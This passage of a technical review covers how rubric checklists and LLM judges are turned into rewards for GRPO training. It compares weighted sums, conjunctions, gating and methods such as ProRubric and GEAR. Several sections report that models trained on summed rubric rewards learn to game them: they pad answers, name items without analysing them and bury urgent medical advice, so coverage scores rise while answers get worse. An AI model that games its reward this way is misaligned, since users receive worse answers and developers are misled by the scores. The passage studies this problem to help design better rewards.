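Kappa gives a different order. For graded criteria, the researchers used a version that weights each error by the square of its size, so an error of one step counts a sixteenth as much as an error of four. Naturalness, a graded criterion, reached 0.72 on this measure, while factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, had an ordinary kappa of 0.64. The two versions aren't directly comparable, and a single yes/no criterion isn't enough to separate the effect of the format from that of the subject. Rao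 and Callison-Burch therefore advise against "treating one format as universally preferable" and suggest yes/no criteria where there is a defensible threshold.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also compared three graded scales and found that judges agreed with people most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale. If a 1–10 holistic score performs poorly, this may be partly because it has too many levels, which a shorter scale could fix without splitting the score into criteria.

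A developer can also keep the grade and derive a pass/fail verdict from it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that misuse what they remember about a user. Its judge rates failure severity from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a failure. A developer who stores the ratings can later change the threshold without running the judge again.

### How verdict errors combine

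Small error rates add up over a long rubric. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the judge wrongly fails a met criterion 3% of the time, independently for each one. A response that meets all ten earns an average of 0.97 if the reward is the share of criteria passed. If the reward is instead a *conjunction*, which gives credit only when every criterion passes, the response earns it with probability

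0.97¹⁰ = 0.74

If a response must pass all ten criteria to earn any reward, and the judge wrongly fails each criterion 3% of the time, a perfect response gets no reward about a quarter of the time. With 30 criteria, roughly the length of RubricHub's medical rubrics, it would pass them all only 40% of the time. An error rate of 3% is also optimistic. At 10%, a perfect response would pass all ten criteria 35% of the time.

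A response that truly fails one criterion and meets the other nine earns the conjunction reward only if the judge correctly passes the nine and wrongly passes the one it fails. In this example, the false-pass rate is 4% for a careful judge and 37% for a lax one. With the careful judge, the response earns the reward with probability 0.97⁹ × 0.04 ≈ 0.03.

| | 4% false passes | 37% false passes |
|---|---|---|
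| Average share passed, perfect response | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Average share passed, flawed response | 0.877 | 0.910 |
| Perfect response passes everything | 74% | 74% |
| Flawed response passes everything | 3% | 28% |

With n criteria, the average gap between the two responses under the sum is

(1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate) / n

The lax judge reduces it from 0.093 to 0.060. When the reward requires every criterion to pass, the perfect response earns it 24 times as often as the flawed one with the careful judge, but only 2.6 times as often with the lax judge.

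These are averages over many verdicts, but GRPO compares a few responses that the judge has usually scored only once. If each response is scored by the share of criteria it passes, the careful judge scores a perfect response above a flawed one 77% of the time, ties them 20% of the time and scores the perfect one lower 3% of the time. The lax judge scores the perfect response higher only 57% of the time and lower 9% of the time.

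Real errors aren't independent. A judge's general impression of a response can influence its verdicts on separate criteria, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this in essay scoring, though no model showed a stronger halo than the more affected of two human raters on either of two essay sets. If the judge in the example always made all ten errors together or none, the perfect response would pass every criterion 97% of the time instead of 74%, and fail every criterion the other 3%. The average share passed would still be 0.97.

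Errors that different judges share are more troublesome. If three judges each wrongly failed 3% of met criteria independently, a majority vote would cut the rate to about 0.3%, and the perfect response would pass all ten criteria 97% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that judges' errors were much less independent than this. They compared the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, with the verdicts of three ordinary language-model judges on the same cases. The judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors. Adding judges therefore removes random errors but leaves most shared ones, which persist long enough for a policy to learn them.

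### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

A judge can assess each criterion in a separate call, or receive the full list in one call and return a verdict on each criterion. Both differ from whole-rubric scoring, where the judge reads the full list and returns a single number.

Judging each criterion in a separate call costs more because the judge reads the conversation and the response every time. Suppose these take up 1,500 tokens, each of ten criteria adds 50, and the judge writes 100 tokens per verdict. Ten calls use 15,500 tokens of input, while one call uses 2,000. The output is 1,000 tokens either way. If output costs five times as much per token as input, ten calls cost about three times as much as one. Caching, which lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed, narrows the gap.

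Judging each criterion in a separate call can be affordable with a cheap judge. In the *Autorubric* training experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts at every step and judged about 7.4 criteria per response. The roughly 95,000 calls over 50 steps cost about $12.

Separate calls also tend to be more accurate. Pan and colleagues found that judges did better with one criterion at a time than with the whole checklist, and that asking for reasoning before the verdict also helped. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), which describes a tool for testing AI applications, compared the two arrangements on hand-labelled examples covering 14 criteria and four organisational uses. Asking for several scores in one prompt "substantially degraded performance", so the tool uses one prompt per criterion.

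The difference isn't always large enough to matter. Rao and Callison-Burch, in their study of Jev, ran three language-model judges both ways on nine sets of human-labelled responses. Individual accuracy figures changed, but their conclusions about how the judges compared with Jev did not. In both arrangements, the judges mostly made the same mistakes as Jev.

Pan and colleagues used less compute to label their own benchmark by combining whole-checklist and separate judgement. Four judges each assessed the whole checklist in one call, and only the criteria they disagreed on were then judged separately. In a test against human labels, verdicts on which all four judges agreed were right 96.6% of the time. This procedure would never recheck the 3.4% that were wrong. A training system could use the same procedure, and could always judge its essential criteria separately.

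## Combining verdicts by adding or by requiring them together

After the judge returns its verdicts, a formula combines them into the one number that GRPO needs. Most systems add up the weights of the criteria that passed. In the fever example, this lets Response B make up for leaving out the warning signs by passing four easier criteria. Researchers call this *compensation*, and several groups have tried to stop it by changing the formula instead of the criteria.

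### The formulas

Let sᵢ be 1 if a response passes criterion i and 0 if it fails, and let wᵢ be the criterion's weight. The *weighted sum* is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If some weights are negative, the denominator counts only the positive ones, as in HealthBench's score.

*Full conjunction* multiplies the verdicts, so the reward is 1 if every criterion passes and 0 otherwise:

R = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

*Grouped conjunction* divides the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if everything in it passes. If Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and Sₖ is the product of the verdicts in that group, then

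R = Σ WₖSₖ / Σ Wₖ

This is the weighted sum when each group has one criterion. When all the criteria are in a single group, a response must pass every one of them. If a criterion describes a mistake, a response passes it by avoiding that mistake.

A *gate* multiplies the weighted sum by the verdict on an essential criterion. A *whole-rubric score* comes straight from the judge without a formula, so this table for the fever example leaves it out:

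| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| Gate on "says when to seek urgent care" | 3/7 | 0 |
| Full conjunction | 0 | 0 |
| Grouped conjunction (two groups) | 0 | 2/7 |

If these were the only two responses in a GRPO group, the sum would give A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1. The gate would reverse the signs, and full conjunction would give both an advantage of zero.

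The last row uses two groups. One covers what to do (urgent care, fluids, rest and light clothing) and has a weight of 5, and the other covers explanation (taking the temperature, plain language) and has a weight of 2. A misses something in each group and earns nothing, while B passes the explanation group. No other grouping would put A ahead, because A can earn credit only if urgent care is a group by itself, and B then passes every other group and again wins by 4/7 to 3/7.

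Grouping does help a more complete response. Suppose Response C gives all the right instructions, including when to seek urgent care, but uses jargon and doesn't explain how to take a temperature. It scores 5/7 under both rules, so it leads B by 1/7 under the sum and 3/7 under grouped conjunction. However, a single judging error can reverse the larger lead. If the judge wrongly fails C on fluids, C drops to 0 under grouped conjunction, below B's 2/7, but only to 4/7 under the sum, level with B.

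Decision analysts face a similar choice. *PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on decisions with several criteria, contrasts the weighted sum with the weighted product, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A zero on any criterion makes the whole product zero. With pass/fail verdicts, the weights have no effect because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power, so the weighted product is equivalent to requiring every criterion to pass.

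### What the policy gains from each criterion

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's response passes criterion i. Under the weighted sum, the expected reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ, so a small increase in pᵢ raises it at a fixed rate:

rate for criterion i = wᵢ / Σ wᵢ

When verdicts are added, the reward for passing a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is or on whether any other criterion passes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this makes it rational to target the easiest criteria. Correctly judging how urgently a patient needs care earns the same reward as a reminder to drink fluids if the two criteria have the same weight, but the reminder takes almost no skill.

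GRPO's sampling adds to the effect. If the policy meets a hard criterion 2% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight responses contain a pass to learn from. If it meets a criterion half the time, 99% of groups contain both passes and fails.

Under grouped conjunction, the rate depends on the rest of the group. If the criteria pass independently of each other, it is

rate for criterion i = (Wₖ / Σ Wₖ) × (probability that everything else in group k passes)

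Suppose the policy's responses include when to seek urgent care 20% of the time, and fluids and rest 90% of the time each. In the group with 5/7 of the total weight, the expected reward rises with the probability of including urgent care at a rate of 5/7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.58. For fluids, the rate is 5/7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.13. Urgent care is therefore worth 4.5 times as much as fluids, the same as the ratio of 90% to 20%, and the criterion that the policy fails most often is worth the most. The developer's weights of 3 and 1 affect only the group's total, so the ratio would still be 4.5 if both criteria had a weight of 1.

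The study presents this as an argument about the reward, not a proof of what training will do. Grouping also has a drawback when two criteria in a group are both hard to meet. If the policy meets each of them 5% of the time, improving on either one raises the reward very little until the other improves too.

### How ProRubric groups criteria

The study's own method, ProRubric, applies grouped conjunction to existing checklists. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro divides each prompt's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph describing what a good answer achieves. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. Each group's weight is the sum of the weights of its criteria.

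In one example, a patient reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Fails if, for example, the response |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | Presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Lists only harmless explanations |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | Leaves out CT imaging of both regions |
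| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon |

Passing some groups still makes up for failing others. A response that fails emergency recognition but passes the rest earns 174 out of 233, or 75% of the reward.

The judge gives each paragraph one verdict, applying the "all must hold" rule itself rather than having a program multiply separate verdicts. For comparison, the researchers also tested *verbatim grouping*, where they kept the original wording and told the judge that every criterion in a group must hold.

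They checked the incentives before training anything by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how much the reward changed, in hundredths:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Verbatim grouping | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
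| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the verdicts were summed, a policy could raise its reward by deleting the key recommendation and naming one extra item. Grouping the criteria removed most of the gain from naming extra items, and the failure clauses penalized needless tests. But deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward very little under any of the rules, perhaps because many of the untrained answers already failed the group it belonged to. The improvement came mainly from no longer rewarding padding.

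### Training on the same criteria with different rules

The choice of rule may matter more in training than in ranking existing responses, because training can push the policy toward responses that the rule scores wrongly. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared four ways of weighting and adding the verdicts. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the rubrics picked the better of two responses 72.2% to 73.2% of the time, whichever rule was used. The study didn't test conjunction, and the responses didn't come from a model trained to exploit any of the four rules.

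*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For the medical experiments, the researchers trained with GRPO on RubricHub prompts for 300 steps, with eight responses per prompt and three training runs per method. They then scored the policies in two ways. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or hidden in other text. They did not use the consensus criteria in training.

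| Reward | 4B coverage | 4B appropriateness | 8B appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| Verbatim grouping | 33.8 | 34.9 | 40.9 |
| Whole-rubric score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 47.6 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 45.8 |

Training on the sum raised the 4B model's coverage by 5.5 points and cut its appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the criteria verbatim recovered about a third of that loss. Rewriting the groups as paragraphs added 1.9 points, which is small compared with the spread across the three verbatim grouping runs (31.9 to 38.8).

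One test prompt resembles this report's running example: "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires an emergency referral that isn't too wordy or indirect. The ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 characters and passed both.

In a repeat of the medical training, most of the sum-trained policy's decline in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when its score fell from 55.8 to 35.9. ProRubric's score was still 50.3 at that point. By step 300, the sum-trained policy had fallen to 23.8 and ProRubric to 35.3, but a developer monitoring only coverage would have had no reason to stop training.

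The judge that assigned these scores was a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than a doctor. On HealthBench's physician labels, it had a macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It also wrote ProRubric's paragraphs, which might have favoured that method, but using another model's paragraphs changed the appropriateness score by less than two points.

GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, scored more harshly but also ranked the untrained model first (33.7) and the model trained with the sum last (14.4). It gave ProRubric 20.3, slightly below verbatim grouping (22.4) and the whole-rubric score (21.6). There is therefore strong evidence that using the sum does harm, but none of the alternatives is clearly best.

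### Other explanations for the drop

The policy trained on the sum wrote answers about four times as long as the untrained model's, which could explain its low appropriateness score. The researchers halved the response limit, which made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test alone doesn't rule out length as the cause. ProRubric provides more convincing evidence against it, because its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 6,800 for the shortened ones, and still scored almost 10 points higher.

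A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, helped the summed reward only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. At a strength of 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3 but coverage fell back to 28.4. ProRubric benefited more than the sum did from a weaker penalty of 0.01, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage.

The researchers also tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. If the original weights were roughly equal, these changes raised the critical criteria from about 14% of the positive weight to about 38%. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly worse than before, though a larger increase might have helped.

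The training prompts weren't the cause either. The researchers fine-tuned the 4B model to imitate RubricHub's released responses, each of which was the best of six samples by rubric score. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on HealthBench coverage. But it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, while ProRubric lost almost nothing. So in medicine, using a rubric to choose good examples worked better than using it as a reward.

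The controls don't show that strict conjunction is necessary. A version of ProRubric that graded each group of criteria on four levels scored 36.3, about the same as the pass/fail version's 36.8. The whole-rubric score did just as well without requiring every criterion to pass. A single large group of criteria also matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, and about two thirds of its sampled response groups gave the policy no training signal because all eight rewards were identical. In the successful versions, the judge considers several criteria together, so no criterion earns credit in isolation.

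Changing the criteria also helped. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every checklist, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as verbatim grouping did. With ProRubric, it raised the score to 43.1. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the new criterion is nearly the same as what the test measures. The result still weakens the claim that the formula alone causes the problem, since nothing in the original checklists penalised an answer for burying its advice.

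### Why medicine suffered most

The researchers repeated the comparison in science, dialogue and writing. To compare the four domains, they used a different appropriateness test, with 200 prompts per domain and four general criteria. One criterion is that the response avoids repetition and unhelpful material. The table shows the change from the untrained 4B model.

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
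|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

A response can meet many criteria in medical rubrics just by mentioning something. In another test on untrained answers, naming an item in medicine earned 32% as much reward as adding real but unrequested material. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and naming an item earned no detectable reward in writing or science. A science criterion might require deriving a threshold energy, which a policy can't do just by naming the concept.

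Science answers got worse anyway because correct extra material still earned reward, and the policy added too much of it. Verbatim grouping recovered only about 3 points in science, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the rewriting seems to matter there. But the science rubrics also average 7.5 criteria instead of about 30, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

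The researchers can't explain why writing improved, but they suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. Long answers are also less of a fault in a story than in advice to a worried parent. On ResearchQA, where thoroughness is part of the goal, the weighted sum beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1 at 4B. Across all seven benchmarks, ProRubric averaged 46.9 and the weighted sum 45.6.

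Even in medicine, ProRubric remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Its reward still adds the groups' scores together, so longer answers can still score higher, and its answers were over three times as long as the untrained model's. Judge models given no rubric disagreed about whether the training had helped. Excluding ties and inconsistent decisions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over ProRubric in 33% of medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. Both preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the sum.

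### Criteria that depend on one another

A response should get credit for meeting some criteria only if it also meets another. Suppose a rubric asks for a medicine suitable for a small child and for instructions on how often to give it. A response that recommends aspirin every six hours fails the medicine criterion, but the judge can correctly pass it on the timing criterion. The weighted sum then gives the response credit for explaining how often to give the wrong medicine.

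*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem false credit propagation. The problem also applies to penalties. For example, a deduction for leaving out a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the response gives medical advice.

Their method, GEAR, draws a graph for each rubric before training, with arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. The judge estimates the probability p that a criterion holds. GEAR then multiplies p by a factor for each condition:

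factor = q + (1 − q) × λ

Here q is the adjusted probability that the condition holds, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that determine whether a criterion applies. If the judge gives the timing criterion 0.9 and the suitable-medicine criterion 0.1, and the second is a strong prerequisite for the first, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The timing criterion then counts as 0.9 × 0.28 ≈ 0.25.

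Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and compared GEAR with three alternatives. One is hard gating, which uses the same graph as GEAR but removes all credit for a criterion if its condition fails. Another includes the condition in the criterion's text and then uses the ordinary sum. The table shows average scores on HealthBench and on benchmarks for writing and Chinese law.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
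|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into the criteria, then added | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the criteria, which needs no new formula, produced more than half of GEAR's gain. A graph with randomly rearranged arrows did slightly worse than no graph, so GEAR's gain did not come simply from reducing some of the credit.

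Hard gating probably did worse than the sum because everything that depends on a condition also loses its credit when the judge wrongly fails that condition. On human-labelled cases, hard gating kept 23% of the credit that the response deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. GEAR also cut the average undeserved credit and penalties from 0.082 to 0.010.

This result seems to conflict with ProRubric's finding that strict grouping helped. One possible reason is that hard gating combines separate verdicts in code, whereas ProRubric's judge assesses a whole group at once and can overlook a trivial shortfall. When a judge assesses each criterion in a rubric separately, its verdicts are rarely all correct. Qian and colleagues edited good answers so that each failed exactly one criterion, then asked judges to assess every criterion separately. DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked only that criterion as failed in just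 27% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 34%.

GEAR's benchmark scores mostly measure what the other study calls coverage, so they can't show whether the answers became less appropriate. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answers to those from the summed reward in 73% of the non-tied cases. They judged how well the answers followed the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct. The researchers found that 92% of the dependencies in their graphs were valid, but they didn't check how many the graphs had missed.

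### Changing the scores before adding them

Compensation was already a problem when developers combined a few reward models instead of long rubrics. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, wanted answers that were both helpful and harmless. They called an answer "good" on a property if it would beat a reference answer, and transformed each reward before adding:

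uᵢ = log σ(rᵢ − reference rewardᵢ)

The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that one answer beats the other. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgements of the different properties are independent for a given answer, that product is the probability that the answer is good on every property.

For example, suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw rewards, which are log-odds, add up to 4.39 for both answers, so the second answer's strength on one property fully offsets its weakness on the other. After the transformation, the comparison is between 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the uneven one, a ratio of 1.8.

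In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, adding transformed rewards produced more answers that improved on both properties than using a weighted sum of raw rewards. The method needs a sensible reference for each prompt, since a constant reference of zero gave worse results than no transformation.

The same idea does nothing for pass/fail verdicts. A transformation turns every fail into some number a and every pass into some larger number b, and the weighted total becomes

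Σ wᵢuᵢ = a Σ wᵢ + (b − a) Σ wᵢsᵢ

This is the ordinary weighted sum multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, so GRPO computes exactly the same advantages. To prevent a pass on one criterion from making up for a fail on another, a rule must score combinations of verdicts, as conjunctions and gates do.

Transforming the verdicts can matter if the system keeps the judge's confidence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each criterion as the judge's log-probability of "yes" minus its log-probability of "no". They found that criteria with equal weights can have very unequal influence, because a judge is much more confident about some criteria than others.

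Suppose Response X fails one criterion with a score of −10 and passes two others with +3 each, while Response Y passes the first with +12 and fails the others with −3 each. X meets more criteria, but its total is −4 and Y's is +6. The researchers' method, Dual-Center Clipping, sorts all the scores in the group and splits them into a low and a high cluster at the point that keeps the scores closest to their cluster's median. Here the medians are −3 and +3. It then moves any score outside that range to the nearer median, so X now totals +3 and Y −3.

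With Mistral-7B as the judge, Dual-Center Clipping put 77.2% of response groups from one dataset in exactly the right order, and raw scores 75.3%. Pass/fail verdicts ordered only 31.4% correctly, largely because they produced many ties, which count as errors in this test. When Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO, its score on WritingBench rose from 43.3 to 52.2 with clipping and to 45.8 with raw scores. They didn't train a model on pass/fail verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ties would matter in training.

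Clipping also doesn't address compensation. In their tests, Fan and colleagues define the better response as the one that meets more criteria, so the fever answer that omits warning signs would count as better than the one that includes them, by four criteria to one.

Another approach changes the weights during training. *Focal Reward* (2026) moves weight from criteria that the policy already satisfies to those with more room for improvement. This could direct more effort towards a neglected essential criterion, but the reward is still a sum. In *MatrixReward* (2026), Shen, Liu and colleagues tested three other methods of this kind on Qwen3-8B, and two scored lower on average than ordinary weighted criteria (53.0 and 52.2 against 54.8).

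Their own method compares every pair of responses on each criterion and records how often each response wins. It then imagines an ideal response with the best result in the group on every criterion, and a worst one with the poorest. The reward is

R = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from ideal)

This method averaged 63.0 on four general benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for adding up the same win rates. A version that scored each response separately reached only 57.9, so most of the method's lead over ordinary criteria came from comparing responses in pairs. The same model judged responses in training and in the final tests, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

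With the rubric's own weights, this rule would rank the correct fever answer, A, first. The distance calculation squares the weights, so the one essential criterion A passes counts as 3² = 9, and the four minor ones B passes count as 1 each. Taking square roots puts A 3 units from the worst response and 2 from the ideal, and B 2 from the worst and 3 from the ideal. A's reward is therefore 0.6 and B's is 0.4. But if the rubric had ten minor criteria and B passed them all, B would again rank first.

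## Sparse reward when every criterion must pass

Requiring every criterion to pass stops a response from making up for a failed criterion by doing well on others. But if the policy rarely meets the whole rubric, nearly all its responses score 0, including fairly good ones. When every response in a GRPO group scores 0, every advantage is zero, so the rewards provide no training signal. The same is true when every response scores 1, though the policy then has less left to learn from that prompt.

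### How often a group is uninformative

Let p be the probability that a response earns the reward, and G the number of responses in the group. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(uninformative group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

Suppose a rubric has eight criteria, each group has eight responses, and the policy meets each criterion independently of the others.

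| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all eight (p) | Uninformative groups |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.43 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.17 | 23% |
| 60% | 0.017 | 87% |

A policy that meets 60% of the criteria has made substantial progress toward a good answer, but when every criterion must pass, it learns nothing from seven groups in eight. If the reward were the share of criteria passed, all eight responses would tie, and so provide no learning signal, in only about one group in 20,000.

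Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the share of uninformative groups slowly. When p is 0.017, doubling the group size to 16 still leaves 76% uninformative, and reaching 50% takes 41 responses.

The criteria in a real rubric aren't independent. If responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, complete successes are more common than in the table. In the extreme case, where each response meets either all eight criteria or none, a 60% pass rate leaves only 2% of groups uninformative.

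Differences in difficulty between prompts have the opposite effect. If p is 0.25 for every prompt, 10% of groups are uninformative. If p is 0.5 for half the prompts and 0 for the rest, the average is still 0.25, but about 50% of groups are uninformative.

In the ProRubric experiments on medical prompts, about two thirds of response groups were uninformative when all the criteria formed a single group. A success rate of 5% on every prompt would produce that figure. Since the prompts surely differed in difficulty, the average success rate could have been higher.

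Sparse reward also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If one response in eight receives the reward, its advantage is √7 = 2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. If that pass was a judging error, the update pushes the policy strongly towards a response that was no better than the rest.

### The case for strictness

Partial credit avoids most ties, but it also rewards incomplete work. *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) trained agents on tasks involving several applications, such as email and calendars. An agent that updates a record but never sends the required notification can meet most of the criteria and still leave the user's problem unsolved. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the trained model averaged 73 out of 100 with partial credit but fully completed only 32% of the tasks.

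*AdvancedIF*, a paper from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the most direct comparison of strict and partial rewards. The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. People wrote the training prompts, one fine-tuned model wrote the rubrics, and another judged the responses. The researchers compared three rewards: 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, the share of criteria met, and the average of the two.

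The evaluation used 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics. Each category averages between 6 and 10 criteria per conversation, and a response counts as correct only if it meets all of them. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and standing instructions from a developer.

| Reward | Complex requests | Earlier instructions | Developer's instructions | Reported average |
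|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Average of both | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward came first, but the table seems to contain errors. The three scores for the mixed reward average 52.8, not 55.7, which would put it last among the trained models. The model rewarded for the share of criteria passed scores lower on complex requests than on earlier instructions, while every other model in the paper does the opposite, so those two figures may have been swapped. Correcting them wouldn't change the average, but the all-or-nothing reward would then lead in all three categories.

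He and colleagues suggest that one reason the all-or-nothing reward won is that the test uses the same all-or-nothing rule. They also suggest that errors in judging individual criteria add noise to the partial reward. This second explanation is less convincing, because the same errors affect the all-or-nothing reward, where one false fail removes all the credit.

Sparse reward was probably not much of a problem in this experiment, because the model already met every criterion in 51% of the test conversations before training. The formula gives the smallest share of uninformative groups when p is 0.5. For groups of eight, that share is under 1%, although variation between prompts would raise it.

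Requiring every criterion to pass also suits instruction following, because the user asked for everything on the list. It would not work for a long medical rubric, because a policy that independently met each of 30 criteria 60% of the time would meet all of them in about two of every ten million responses.

### Partial credit that still favours finishing

The mixed reward is a sensible design, though its result is hard to interpret. With eight equally weighted criteria, a response that meets seven earns 0.44 and one that meets all eight earns 1, so meeting the last remaining criterion adds nine times as much reward as meeting any earlier one.

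If no response in a group meets every criterion, the all-or-nothing half of the reward is zero for all of them. The other half is the share of criteria met, divided by two, and GRPO cancels this factor of two when it divides by the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore the same as with ordinary partial credit. The policy still learns from groups where a strict reward would give no signal, but meeting some criteria can again make up for failing others, so the friendly fever answer that omits warning signs can get the highest reward.

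Some tasks allow partial credit without compensation because their checks have a natural order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, trained models to turn compiled programs back into C source code. One part of the reward depends on how far the generated code gets:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1 |
| Compiles but crashes or times out | −0.6 |
| Runs but gives a wrong output | −0.3 |
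| Passes every test | 1 |

Suppose two attempts in a group of four don't compile, one crashes and one gives a wrong output. A pass/fail reward would score all four the same, so the policy would learn nothing from them. These graded rewards produce advantages of −0.93, −0.93, +0.42 and +1.44, so the policy learns to write code that gets further. Code that doesn't compile can't earn credit at a later stage, because the later tests never run. Passing every test earns 1.3 more than giving a wrong output, while the best and worst failures differ by only 0.7.

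The experiments don't show how much the stages help. With the smallest model, 73.2% of the recovered functions on one benchmark ran and gave the right outputs. This fell to 61.8% without the compile-and-test reward, but removing that reward also removed the final pass/fail result, not just the stages. The full reward also includes two continuous scores for similarity to the original source code, one for its structure and one for how values pass between variables (data flow). These scores would make ties rare even if the tests returned only pass or fail. Removing the structure score lowered the result by 8 points, and removing the data-flow score lowered it by 12.

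Liu and colleagues also gave credit across attempts. Their model gets up to three attempts, with error messages between them. The total reward is mostly the last attempt's score, plus a little credit for earlier attempts, minus a penalty when an attempt is worse than the best so far. When they rewarded only the last attempt, the success rate dropped to 61.0%.

Most criteria for a fever answer have no such order. A response can be right about fluids even if it is wrong about thermometers, and vice versa, so a developer would have to order the criteria by importance.

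### Rewards designed to vary

Another approach is to choose a reward that spreads out the scores of the responses in each group. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about heart problems. They excluded training prompts with fewer than four criteria, because short rubrics tend to produce trivial rewards. They tested two "variance-aware" rewards that keep partial credit. One of them, called Complexity, adds a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of criteria, on the reasoning that meeting 17 of 18 criteria is a greater achievement than meeting 5 of 5.

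They trained Qwen3-14B with each reward, using groups of six, and tested it on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.362 |
| Weighted sum | 0.396 |
| Whole-rubric score | 0.412 |
| Other variance-aware reward (Hybrid) | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.502 |

The lead of about 0.1 over the weighted sum is large for a sample of 500, but its cause is unclear. The weighted sum already gives partial credit, and none of these models used an all-or-nothing reward, so avoiding one can't explain the gain.

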